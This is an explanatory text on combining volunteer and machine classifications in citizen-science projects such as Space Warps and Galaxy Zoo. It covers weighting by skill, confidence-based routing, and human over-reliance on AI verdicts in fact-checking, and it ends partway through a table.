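Space Warps estimates skill mainly from gold questions. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) reports on the project's first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images over eight months. The site mixed in training images, which were either real images with a simulated lens added or images that experts had found to contain no lens. These made up 40% of what a new volunteer saw, falling gradually to 10%, and the volunteer got feedback on each one.

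The Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP) keeps a running estimate of each volunteer's sensitivity and specificity, based on the training images. Both start at 0.5, as for a coin toss, so a newcomer's answers initially have no effect on the probability that an image contains a lens. When the volunteer classifies a new image, SWAP updates that probability using the same multiplication as step 3 of Dawid-Skene.

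For example, an image might have a 2% prior probability of containing a lens (odds of 2 to 98), and volunteers might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so five successive "yes" answers raise the probability to 8%, 29%, 65%, 89% and 97%. A "no" multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so a "no" instead of a fifth "yes" lowers the probability from 89% to 51%.

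Real lenses are much rarer than this, so the first search started each image at a probability of 0.02%. An image that fell below one in ten million was retired from the site, which freed volunteers to look at new ones. An image that rose above 95% became a candidate. With the volunteers in the example, it would take four "no" answers in a row to retire an image and eight "yes" answers in a row to make it a candidate. Real images typically needed about ten classifications to reach either threshold.

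Retiring images risks losing the lenses that are hardest to see. If each volunteer has a 90% chance of spotting a lens, independently of the others, the first four will all miss it once in 10,000 times. If each has a one-in-three chance, they will all miss it about 20% of the time. SWAP uses a volunteer's average sensitivity for both easy and hard lenses.

On the training images, SWAP found about 90% of the simulated lenses with few false alarms. Marshall and colleagues compared this with a version that fixed everyone's sensitivity and specificity at 0.75, which amounts to an unweighted vote. That version never reached 80% in the first stage, or 60% in a second stage with harder images. So weighting helped a good deal, though the researchers had chosen fairly visible simulated lenses and expected to find a smaller share of real ones. Volunteers could also read a discussion forum before classifying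 an image, so their answers were not strictly independent.

Confusion matrices also let SWAP use the answers of people who are consistently wrong. If a volunteer gets every training image wrong, each answer is perfect evidence for the opposite. A volunteer who says "yes" to everything provides no information, because the answer is equally likely whether or not there is a lens.

Space Warps has since extended SWAP from yes-or-no answers to grades. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 769 volunteers graded possible lenses from the Euclid space telescope as definite, probable, possible or not a lens. Each volunteer needed a matrix with 16 entries, but the project had only 48 training images, so the individual estimates were noisy. Treating the whole crowd as one contributor with a single matrix still worked well for non-lenses, which reached a probability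 of 85% after four classifications. For definite lenses, individual matrices reached a confident answer much faster than the single matrix did.

Holloway and colleagues found that one researcher's grade was worth only 1.9 volunteers' grades when the image was not a lens. Removing every image with more than a 90% probability of being a non-lens would have spared researchers 70% of the non-lenses and lost 1.5% of the definite and probable lenses. These figures are based on treating the researchers' consensus as the truth, but the researchers often disagreed. A 90% probability means that the researchers would very likely call the image a non-lens, and they could be wrong.

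### Four answers from copies of one model

The 89% in the worked example depends on four contributors making independent errors. Suppose instead that all four are copies of one model and always give the same answer. The chance of four "yes" answers is then 0.9 if there is a lens and 0.2 if there is not, the same as for a single "yes". The first answer should multiply the odds by 4.5, which raises the probability to 8%, and the other three should change nothing.

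Copies that give somewhat varied answers fall in between. In the middle column below, each later answer repeats the first half the time and is otherwise independent:

| "Yes" answers | Independent contributors | Half copied | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 65% | 19% | 8% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 8% |

Testing each copy on more gold questions would not correct the 89%. The sensitivity and specificity were already right, and the error came from multiplying them as if the copies were unrelated contributors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models, two of them closely related. In this case, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it has the exact error rates of all three models.

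In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), language models estimated how a group of people would judge something. One estimate from a model was about as good as the average of three to five people's own judgments, but more samples from the same model added little.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study the same problem in checking labels. Suppose the question is which of two texts is better, and the current label favours the longer one. A second judge may approve the label because it is correct, or because both judges tend to prefer long texts. If that bias persists, a system that treats approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Yang and colleagues instead track the probability of each combination of correct or incorrect label and biased or unbiased judges. Their software uses these probabilities to select the next step: another check, a new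 label or a final ruling. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the combinations reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. This gain is modest and depends on having a reasonable model of the bias.

### Complications with AI contributors

A company may update an AI model without changing its name, and the model's old record then describes the previous version. Suppose a model has found 180 of 200 simulated lenses, for a sensitivity of 0.9, and an update cuts its real sensitivity to 0.5. After 20 more lenses, a running record like SWAP's would still show about 0.86. Giving recent answers more weight would reveal the drop sooner but make the estimates noisier. Dawid-Skene cannot represent the change because it assumes constant behaviour.

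One account may also send its questions to several models. If half its answers come from a model that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 55% of the time, the account's measured accuracy is 75%. A "yes" from the account then multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by 3, when the correct factor is 19 for the better model and about 1.2 for the worse one. Conversely, several accounts may run the same model and look like independent contributors. A project that records the model and version behind each answer can track each version's accuracy separately and stop counting copies as independent.

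AI contributors also produce far more answers than people do, so a project can measure their accuracy precisely. With ten simulated lenses, an estimated sensitivity of 0.9 has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, but with 10,000 the error falls to 0.3 points. That precision requires many different gold questions. At two items a minute, the pace of the Stall Catchers bot GAIA, a bot would finish the 48 Euclid training images in 24 minutes. High volume also makes a mistake shared by the bots more dangerous under Dawid-Skene, because their votes can dominate the method's first estimate of the correct answers.

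The hardest problem may be that a contributor's skill varies from item to item, for people as well as AI agents. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) applied SWAP to a search for astronomical objects that change in brightness, and plotted the skill of 3,158 volunteers separately for brighter and fainter objects. Basic SWAP ignores this difference. One remedy is to estimate how difficult each item is. A method called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for use with language models, gives the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the contributor's ability and β is how easy the item is. But each item gets only one β, so the formula does not fit items that are easy for people and hard for models, which are the items where knowing whom to trust matters most in a mixed crowd.

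### Putting human and language-model labels together

Another remedy is to give each contributor a different weight for each kind of item. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tried this on news headlines, some genuine and some with the demographic groups swapped, such as "men" for "women". Eighteen language models rated how likely each headline was to be real, and the researchers combined these ratings with those of people from an earlier experiment. Averaging several models could make bias worse, because the models tended to share it. Separate weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity improved accuracy and reduced bias, and groups that mixed people and models did better than groups of either alone. The researchers learned the weights from headlines they knew to be genuine or altered, so a project would need many gold questions in every category to do the same.

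The choice of aggregation method can matter more than the decision to mix people and models. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, compared GPT-4 with 415 paid workers at sorting 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background or method. Workers gave each segment 20 labels through each of two interfaces, 127,080 in all. A biomedical expert supplied the reference answers. GPT-4 got 83.6% right, while majority votes of all the workers got 44% and 48% with the two interfaces.

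The best result for workers alone, 81.5%, came from "one-coin" Dawid-Skene, which gives each worker a single accuracy figure instead of a full matrix. That result excluded workers the researchers had removed for poor work. With all workers included, the same method and interface gave 51.7%. The researchers decided whom to remove using both a small set of expert labels and agreement with the majority.

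He et al. then combined GPT-4's labels with the workers', treating GPT-4 as one more worker. The best combination reached 87.5%, partly because the workers were better than GPT-4 at recognising findings. But only two of the 16 combinations of interface and aggregation method did better than GPT-4 alone, and people running a project without reference answers would not have known which two to use.

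Many projects also drop contributors who disagree with the rest. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected human and language-model labels for questions about how long everyday events last. For each batch, the researchers used an aggregation method called MACE to rate the crowdworkers' competence, and repeatedly discarded the lowest-rated worker until the rest agreed well enough. They also excluded two of six language models for low agreement, then used MACE to weight the remaining people and models. The remaining workers agreed substantially, but the procedure guaranteed this by continuing until they did. It would also have removed a worker who was right when the others were wrong.

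When people disagree for good reasons, the weights also determine whose view the system reproduces. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combined judgments by three experts, five crowdworkers and the language model GPT-4o-mini on which of two text summaries was better, with ties allowed. The researchers estimated a confusion matrix for each person. For the model, they estimated how much it favoured a summary because of its position by showing it each pair in both orders. This needs no gold questions, because a real preference should stay with the same summary when the order changes.

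They then tested how well the system could predict the answers of a person whose labels it had not seen for those pairs:

| Evidence used | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people and the model | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| The model only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

Adding the model made the system much better at predicting experts' judgments and much worse at predicting crowdworkers'. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model's judgments were closer to the experts', while the crowdworkers outnumbered the experts and dominated the human consensus. Combining people and the model is therefore a clear improvement over using either alone if the experts are right, but it makes the results worse if the aim is to learn what ordinary readers prefer. Organisers cannot use agreement among contributors to choose between these aims, so they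 have to decide before they choose the weights.

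## Dividing the work between machines and volunteers

Weighting contributors' answers helps only with items that someone has looked at, and telescopes now photograph far more galaxies than volunteers can classify. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, estimated that volunteers would need five years to classify the roughly 350,000 suitable galaxies in one sky survey if each galaxy needed 40 answers. Projects such as Galaxy Zoo therefore have a machine classify some items and give the rest to volunteers.

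### Confidence-based routing

The usual way to divide the work is confidence-based routing, which accepts the machine's answer when its confidence is high and sends the other items to people:

1. Volunteers label a first batch of items.
2. The machine trains on those labels.
3. The machine gives every remaining item an answer and a confidence score.
4. The system accepts the answers that score above a chosen threshold and sends the other items to volunteers.
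5. The machine retrains on the new labels, and steps 3 and 4 begin again.

The hybrid confirmation tree asked at least one person about every item, and on all six datasets it was less accurate than the machine alone. Routing can be more accurate than the machine because people's answers replace the machine's only where the machine is unsure. If s is the share of items that go to people, h is people's accuracy on those items and m is the machine's accuracy on the same items, the gain over the machine alone is

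s × (h − m).

Suppose a machine classifies 100,000 items and gets 90% right. It is confident about 80,000 of them and gets 97% of those right, but it gets only 62% of the other 20,000 right. If volunteers classify those 20,000 instead and get 85% right, the whole system reaches 94.6%. If they get only 60% right, it reaches 89.6%, slightly worse than the machine alone. The result therefore depends on volunteers' accuracy on the items the machine passes on, rather than their average accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time on ordinary images may do much worse on the blurred ones that the machine passes on.

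The first condition for a gain is that people do better than the machine on the items that are hard for it. The second is that the machine's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right about 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. At that accuracy, the 80,000 answers accepted without human review contain 2,400 errors. If the machine reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, they contain 8,000. In the worst case, the confidence score is unrelated to difficulty, and people receive a random fifth of the items.

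### Galaxy Zoo's first test

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers a branching series of questions about each galaxy, starting with whether it is smooth or has features such as a disc. Its second version, Galaxy Zoo 2, collected a median of 44 classifications per galaxy. In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018), Beck, Scarlata and colleagues replayed the archived votes day by day to see how much of the work on the first question a better system could have saved.

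They began by replacing the large, roughly fixed number of votes with SWAP, the method from Space Warps that stops collecting votes on an image once the answer is clear enough. Then they added a random forest, a classifier that averages many simple decision trees. It used five measurements of a galaxy's shape, such as how concentrated and how symmetrical its light is, and trained each night on the galaxies that volunteers had already classified. By day 12 it had trained on more than 40,000 galaxies and was no longer improving much, so the system applied it to the remaining 230,000. The system accepted the classifier's answer for the more than 70,000 galaxies where its probability was at least 90%, and left the others available to volunteers and to later versions of the classifier.

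| Method | Days | Galaxies settled | Volunteer classifications | Agreement with original labels | Featured galaxies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo 2 | 430 | 285,962 | 14,144,142 | – | – |
| SWAP | 92 | 226,124 | 2,298,772 | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| SWAP and classifier | 32 | 210,803 | 936,887 | 93.1% | 94.0% |

The first row overstates the saving, because the original volunteers also answered the later questions. For a fairer comparison, Beck and colleagues worked out how many votes Galaxy Zoo 2 needed for the first question alone. On that basis, the combined system classified about eight times as many galaxies for the same number of votes.

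Adding the classifier to SWAP reduced the number of volunteer classifications per galaxy from about ten to between four and five. Agreement with the original labels fell by only 2.6 percentage points, but the share of featured galaxies that the system missed rose from 1% to 6%. That miss rate would probably be acceptable for a rough census, but it might not be for a project looking for unusual spirals.

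These percentages measure agreement with the majority of the original volunteers, who could be wrong. The classifier labelled 7,060 galaxies as featured that most volunteers had called smooth. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that most did have features. Many were plain discs without spiral arms or strong bars, which volunteers may not have thought of as features. The classifier worked from measurements rather than pictures, so it made different mistakes from the volunteers, and some of its apparent errors were corrections. But this check covered only one direction of disagreement, so it does not show how many of the galaxies that the classifier confidently called smooth really had features.

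### Choosing which galaxies to learn from

The next version of the system used volunteers mainly to train the machine. Walmsley and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what share of volunteers would give each answer about a galaxy. The network then selected the galaxies whose labels would improve it most, a strategy called active learning.

To find those galaxies, the researchers ran the network many times on the same image, each time with a random half of certain internal units switched off. Each run behaves like a slightly different model trained on the same data. The value of asking volunteers about the galaxy is

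(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions),

where entropy measures uncertainty. For one yes-or-no answer, it ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. If every run gives "featured" a 50% chance, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero. The galaxy is ambiguous, and all the runs already agree that it is. If half the runs say 95% and half say 5%, the average is still 50%, but each run is fairly sure of itself, with an entropy of about 0.29 bits. The difference is 0.71 bits, so a label would help a good deal by showing which runs are wrong.

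Active learning can send volunteers different galaxies than confidence-based routing would. An ambiguous galaxy may add nothing new to the network's training and still need a person to look at it. Walmsley and colleagues similarly note that the galaxies most informative for the model aren't necessarily the most informative for science.

In a simulation with archived votes, the network started with 256 random galaxies and added 128 in each round, chosen by active learning. On the smooth-or-featured question, it needed 256 new galaxies to reach the same error as with 640 random ones, a saving of 60%. On the harder question of whether a galaxy has a central bar, the saving was about 35%. These were the largest savings at any point in the simulations. Random selection had caught up by about 3,000 galaxies on the first question and 6,000 on the second, so active learning made the network learn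 faster but did not improve its final performance.

The same experiment tested how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy. On the bar question, its confidence scores implied that the predicted vote share would be within 20 percentage points of the real one for 2,320 of 2,500 test galaxies, but it was that close for only 2,075. Those predictions were averaged over 30 runs, and a single run was about twice as overconfident. Projects need to check a neural network's confidence scores against known answers before using them to decide which items people won't see.

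### Routing in live projects

Galaxy Zoo has since used these methods with real volunteers. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) reports that active learning helped choose which galaxies volunteers saw in the DECaLS project, and that the project showed the galaxies that seemed most informative for the model to more volunteers than the others.

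A later project, Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, ran from October 2022 to May 2023. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that at least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. The project used their answers to adapt Zoobot, a neural network already trained on earlier Galaxy Zoo projects, to the new images. For the second batch of 30,676 images, the system stopped showing an image to volunteers if Zoobot was 90% confident that fewer than a fifth of them would choose "features or disk". The system retrained Zoobot each week on all the answers so far and could show an image again if Zoobot's prediction changed.

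Zoobot retired 77.8% of the second batch early, including 528 images that no volunteer saw. The average image needed 14 classifications instead of 40, which saved around 800,000 classifications. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The final version of Zoobot matched the volunteers' answers to the first question on 100% of the galaxies tested, but Pearson and colleagues tested it only on galaxies where more than 80% of volunteers had agreed, and Zoobot had trained on those same galaxies. They acknowledge that a good result was to be expected. The result is weak evidence of Zoobot's accuracy on the images that left the project after four or five votes.

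Work on Euclid's images has taken the division of labour further. *Euclid* (2026), a study of galaxies in clusters, describes a catalogue for which 9,976 volunteers classified 114,000 galaxies. Their classifications were used to train Zoobot, and the vote shares that the catalogue gives for 380,111 galaxies are all Zoobot's predictions of how volunteers would have answered.

The search for gravitational lenses in Euclid's first main data release, which came out in November 2026, kept people closer to the final decision. According to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026), neural networks scored more than 68 million objects. Volunteers on Space Warps then made over 4.5 million classifications of 300,000 objects, and researchers inspected just over 30,000. The companion paper, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE)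 A* (2026), reports that 220,000 objects were selected for volunteers based on their machine scores. The search produced about 15,000 high-grade lens candidates.

The project still needed people because only about 5% of the objects that reached the volunteers ended up as high-grade candidates. A catalogue made from the networks' selection alone would have been mostly false alarms. After the volunteers had finished, about half of the remaining objects were good enough. The networks had first removed more than 99% of the objects, which people could not have done. They came from different teams and were sensitive to different shapes of lens, which should have made it less likely that they all missed the same lenses.

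Even the training labels may not have to come from volunteers in future. In *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a galaxy classifier learns from a general-purpose model that can interpret images. The paper notes that volunteers' labels take more resources to collect as surveys expand. A project that trained its classifier this way would still need some human answers to check whether that model was right.

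### Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU

A project can also divide the work without using the machine's confidence estimates. Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU, which launched in August 2024, studies images from a radio telescope survey of the southern sky. A distant galaxy may appear as several separate blobs, and somebody has to work out which blobs belong together and which visible galaxy they come from. Vardoulaki, Tang and colleagues explain in *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025) that automated programs handle compact sources well but struggle with these extended ones.

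The project therefore measures how complex each image is with a method related to file compression, because images with more structure are harder to compress. Large, complex sources go to volunteers, and small, simple ones go to automated programs. In the first phase, this left volunteers with 6,230 extended sources from a survey with 287,555 detected radio components. Volunteers mark the related components, identify the host galaxy and add descriptive tags such as "hourglass" or "bent".

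This rule doesn't need a calibrated classifier. That helps with rare objects, because a model can assign very high confidence to its label for something unlike anything in its training data. But if an unusual source looks simple, the rule will send it to the automated programs.

Vardoulaki and colleagues report that volunteers are particularly good at recognising rare or ambiguous sources, and that adding them improves the identification of complex shapes over automated programs alone. This difference in ability is what makes routing worthwhile. But they give no error rates and refer to a paper still in preparation. The project had more than 2,500 volunteers and 97,000 classifications at that point, so a proper comparison should be possible. The project also planned to feed volunteers' answers back into the automated programs, but had not yet done so.

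### What people never see

Cosmic Dawn gives the best measurement of what routing can miss. Its rule for retiring a galaxy depended only on whether the galaxy had features. Zoobot made no predictions for the question about rare features, where volunteers could report a gravitational lens, so a galaxy could be retired as "smooth" even if its image contained a lens.

Near the end of the project, the team took the images that had not received a full set of votes, removed those that Zoobot had classified as stars, artefacts or badly framed, and put the remaining 22,587 into a mobile app. Volunteers using the app marked only whether each image contained a lens. Experts then reviewed the candidates from the app, the main project and the discussion forum, and kept 57 lenses, 21 of which had come from the app alone.

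More than a third of the lenses would have been missing if the team had accepted the first round of routing as final. The routing may not explain all of these misses, because volunteers using the app answered a direct question about lenses, while those in the main project reached that question last, and 27 of the 57 lenses received the lowest of the three grades. Still, Zoobot had retired most of the app's images early, and the team found the missing lenses only because it went back and showed those images to people.

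Volunteers on the forum had also tagged 34 of the 57 lenses, including 11 that no other method found. The team had asked for lens tags, but a forum lets people report things that nobody thought to ask about. Fortson and colleagues argue that people catch anomalies and contextual errors that AI misses. Volunteers can do this only with images they have seen, so retiring images early takes away the chance.

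Retraining may not correct the machine's errors, because once routing begins, most new labels come from items it classified with low confidence. If it misclassifies a whole class of galaxies with high confidence, those galaxies leave the queue with few or no human answers, and the next round of training has few labels that could correct the error. Beck and colleagues suggested having people review some of the items retired on the machine's classification. That review measures the machine's errors fairly only if the items are chosen at random.

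### Correcting a count with a random sample

A random sample can also correct totals that come from a biased machine. Suppose a classifier marks 12% of 100,000 galaxies as spirals. The project draws 1,000 galaxies at random and has people label them all. On this sample the machine marks 11.5% as spirals, and people mark 14.5%. The machine is therefore 3 percentage points too low on the sample, and adding this to its figure for the full set gives

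12% + (14.5% − 11.5%) = 15%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The people's figure of 14.5% is also an unbiased estimate, but it doesn't use the machine's labels for the other 99,000 galaxies. The machine marked a smaller share of galaxies as spirals in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few spirals, and the method adjusts for that.

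How much precision it adds depends on how often the machine and the people agree galaxy by galaxy. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the 1,000: people see a spiral that the machine missed in 40, and the machine marks one that people reject in 10. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

√[(0.05 − 0.03²)/1,000] ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

With only the people's labels, the standard error would be √(0.145 × 0.855/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. People would have to label about 2,500 galaxies instead of 1,000 to match the corrected estimate's precision without the machine. But if the classifier disagreed with people on more than about 12.5% of the sample, this simple version of the method would be less precise than using the people's labels alone.

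The sample has to come from all 100,000 galaxies, including those the machine was confident about. The labels from galaxies routed to volunteers can't serve as the sample, because those galaxies are the hardest, and the machine's errors on them may be quite different from its errors on the rest. The volunteers' labels also have to be correct. If volunteers overlook faint spiral arms, the corrected total will be too low by the same amount.

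The correction raises the total from 12,000 spirals to about 15,000, but it doesn't change any individual label, so the other 3,000 remain unidentified. An astronomer can use the new total to estimate how common spirals are, but not to find the missing ones and observe them.

It also works badly for very rare objects. Euclid's search found roughly one high-grade lens candidate for every 4,500 objects that the networks scored, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. A project can sample more heavily among objects with middling scores and give those objects less weight in the estimate. But finding even a few of the lenses to which the networks gave very low scores would still take a great many human answers if the checks were random, because the low-scoring group is enormous.

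### How volunteers respond

These savings all depend on volunteers continuing to take part when the machine takes the easy images. Galaxy Zoo tested this between May and September 2019 in an experiment that Gal, Segal and colleagues (2022) describe in *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*. New volunteers could choose between the classic project, which showed galaxies in sequence, and an enhanced one, which prioritized galaxies that were difficult for a neural network to classify. The researchers randomly divided those who chose the enhanced version into five groups. Four saw different messages about working with the machine, and the fifth saw no message.

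| Group | Classifications per volunteer | Sessions per volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 19.48 | 1.47 |
| Enhanced, no message | 36.00 | 3.08 |
| Enhanced, message about hard galaxies | 46.36 | 4.12 |

The most successful message told volunteers that computers were classifying the easy galaxies and ended "We need you to classify the hard ones!" People who saw it didn't do significantly more in each session, but they came back more often. A message saying that the computer needed volunteers' classifications to learn also significantly increased how many they made. Messages about improving accuracy or efficiency had less effect.

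Volunteers chose between the groups in the table's first two rows themselves, so harder galaxies may not be the reason contributions nearly doubled. Those who opted for a new system with AI may have been keener to begin with. Gal and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching volunteers with similar behaviour, such as the length of their sessions. After matching, the difference in sessions between the classic group and the enhanced group without a message was no longer statistically significant. So there is no good evidence here that routing on its own makes people more active or drives them away.

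The comparison between the messages is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random, but they excluded 456 people who had opted out of receiving messages. Only people in the message groups could opt out, so this probably removed some of the least enthusiastic members from those groups and nobody from the group without messages. The true effect of the message may therefore be smaller than the 29% difference in classifications.

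Gal and colleagues found no drop in the quality of volunteers' answers. They had no known answers to check against, so they compared the volunteers' answers with those Galaxy Zoo had collected a year earlier. People in the enhanced groups also spent longer on each galaxy, perhaps because they took more care or just because the images were harder.

In Cosmic Dawn, the most active 18% of logged-in volunteers did 80% of the logged-in work. In an earlier Galaxy Zoo project with a similar number of images, the top 9% did 80%. Pearson and colleagues suggest that more interesting images may have kept more people involved in Cosmic Dawn. However, the comparison is weak because the earlier project had around ten times as many volunteers and the two differed in other ways.

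Some volunteers object to the machines themselves. Nearly a third of projects on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, now use machine learning. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) describes surveys of the platform's mailing list, three of which drew more than 1,000 responses each. Opinions ranged from excitement to outright mistrust, and the main concern was that AI would harm data quality. Most respondents thought volunteers should never use AI to complete their tasks, or should use it only for very specific ones. The surveys were meant to guide discussion rather than measure opinion, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

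Zooniverse now asks research teams to explain how they use AI, and it wants volunteers to be able to choose whether to join projects that use it. This is fair to the volunteers, but it recreates the difficulty of the 2019 experiment. If people who dislike AI avoid those projects, high activity among those who remain will not show that volunteers in general are happy with the use of AI.

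## When people check with a machine's help

Routing leaves people with the items that are hard for a machine, and the project then has to decide whether to show them the machine's answer. People are there to catch the machine's mistakes, and they tend to catch fewer once they have seen its answer, even though they are free to disagree with it.

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a person 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. Working alone, the person would disagree with 75% of the machine's wrong answers. Now suppose the person sees the machine's answer first, half the time copies it without checking, and otherwise works as before. They disagree with only 37.5% of its wrong answers, and the share of questions both get wrong rises from 5% to 12.5%. But the person's accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5%, because the machine they copy is more accurate,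 and their agreement with the machine rises from 65% to 82.5%. Someone tracking either accuracy or agreement would see an improvement, even though the person was catching half as many of the machine's mistakes.

The order in which people see information affects their estimates even when no machine is involved. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw background information and an arbitrary number (an "anchor"), then made an estimate. Their estimates were closer to the anchor when they saw it before the background information than after it.

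### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If people answer before they see the machine's answer, a project can count both:

| First answers | Person switches to the machine's answer | Person keeps their own |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, machine wrong | Over-reliance | Mistake caught |
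| Person wrong, machine right | Person corrected | Under-reliance |

If a study doesn't record people's own answers before they see the machine's, researchers can't tell whether someone who accepted a wrong answer was misled or would have made the same mistake alone. They can then estimate over-reliance only on average, by comparing people who had help with people who didn't.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told the workers that the figures came from an AI, but had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. Workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

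Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was no lower. A project that asks reviewers to correct an output, and not just reject it, should therefore expect fewer objections, both valid and mistaken. Workers who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey on attitudes to AI. Offering a small bonus to the top 10% made no meaningful difference.

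### The DeepMind fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested routing and several kinds of help on the same task. Raters had to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. Google's Gemini chatbot had written the sentences for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference answers were the majority view of three people trained in fact-checking.

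The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, which was fairly well calibrated. Models have improved a great deal since, so the AI's accuracy in this study is out of date, but how people react to different kinds of help may change more slowly.

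In the first wave, 475 people recruited online worked without AI help. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%.

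The gain follows from the routing formula. The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human majority on 71.3%, so switching to people added 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

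In the second wave, the researchers gave separate groups of about 72 people different parts of the AI's output. One group had no help and the other nine had some combination of the following:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotations the AI had selected, always with the search results.
- **Reasoning:** the AI's explanation of whether each claim was accurate.
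- **Verdict:** its rating of the sentence, and of each claim if the reasoning was included.
- **Confidence:** a percentage with a label of low, medium or high.

Of the nine kinds of help, only evidence significantly improved single raters' accuracy on the 280 routed sentences. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why:

| Help | Accuracy where AI was right | Accuracy where AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
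|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than unaided raters where the AI was right and about 16 points worse where it was wrong. They followed the AI without being able to tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. Adding a confidence score did not prevent the harm.

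Seeing evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and people who don't see a verdict have to reach their own. People given only search results scored 68.7%, hardly better than people with no help.

On sentences the AI got wrong, showing people its verdict alone did not significantly increase their errors, but showing the verdict with a confidence score did. This is odd, because the scores on these sentences were low and roughly accurate. Perhaps people read "60%" as a reason to accept the verdict, although for a yes-or-no question it is only slightly better than chance.

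Routing also changes which kind of help is best. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 7 points where the AI was right and lost about 19 where it was wrong. At those rates, adding them helps overall only if the AI is right on more than about 74% of the sentences people see. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of the routed ones. This calculation assumes people would react to the AI the same way on easier sentences, which they may not.

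The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If no kind of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be nearly 20%. When the AI was wrong, the increase in errors from reasoning and verdicts had a p-value below 0.001.

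Every kind of help also made raters slower, and those who saw only search results took longest. In a further test, offering raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

### When practice made help useless

To collect enough ratings for majority votes with evidence, the researchers ran another round open to everyone who had taken part before. The majority was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Evidence may not account for all of the improvement over 89.3%, because many of these raters had more practice than those in the first wave.

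A third wave drew on the same pool of raters, who by then were more experienced. Unaided single raters were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. With majority votes on the routed sentences, the whole system performed as follows:

| Wave and help | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
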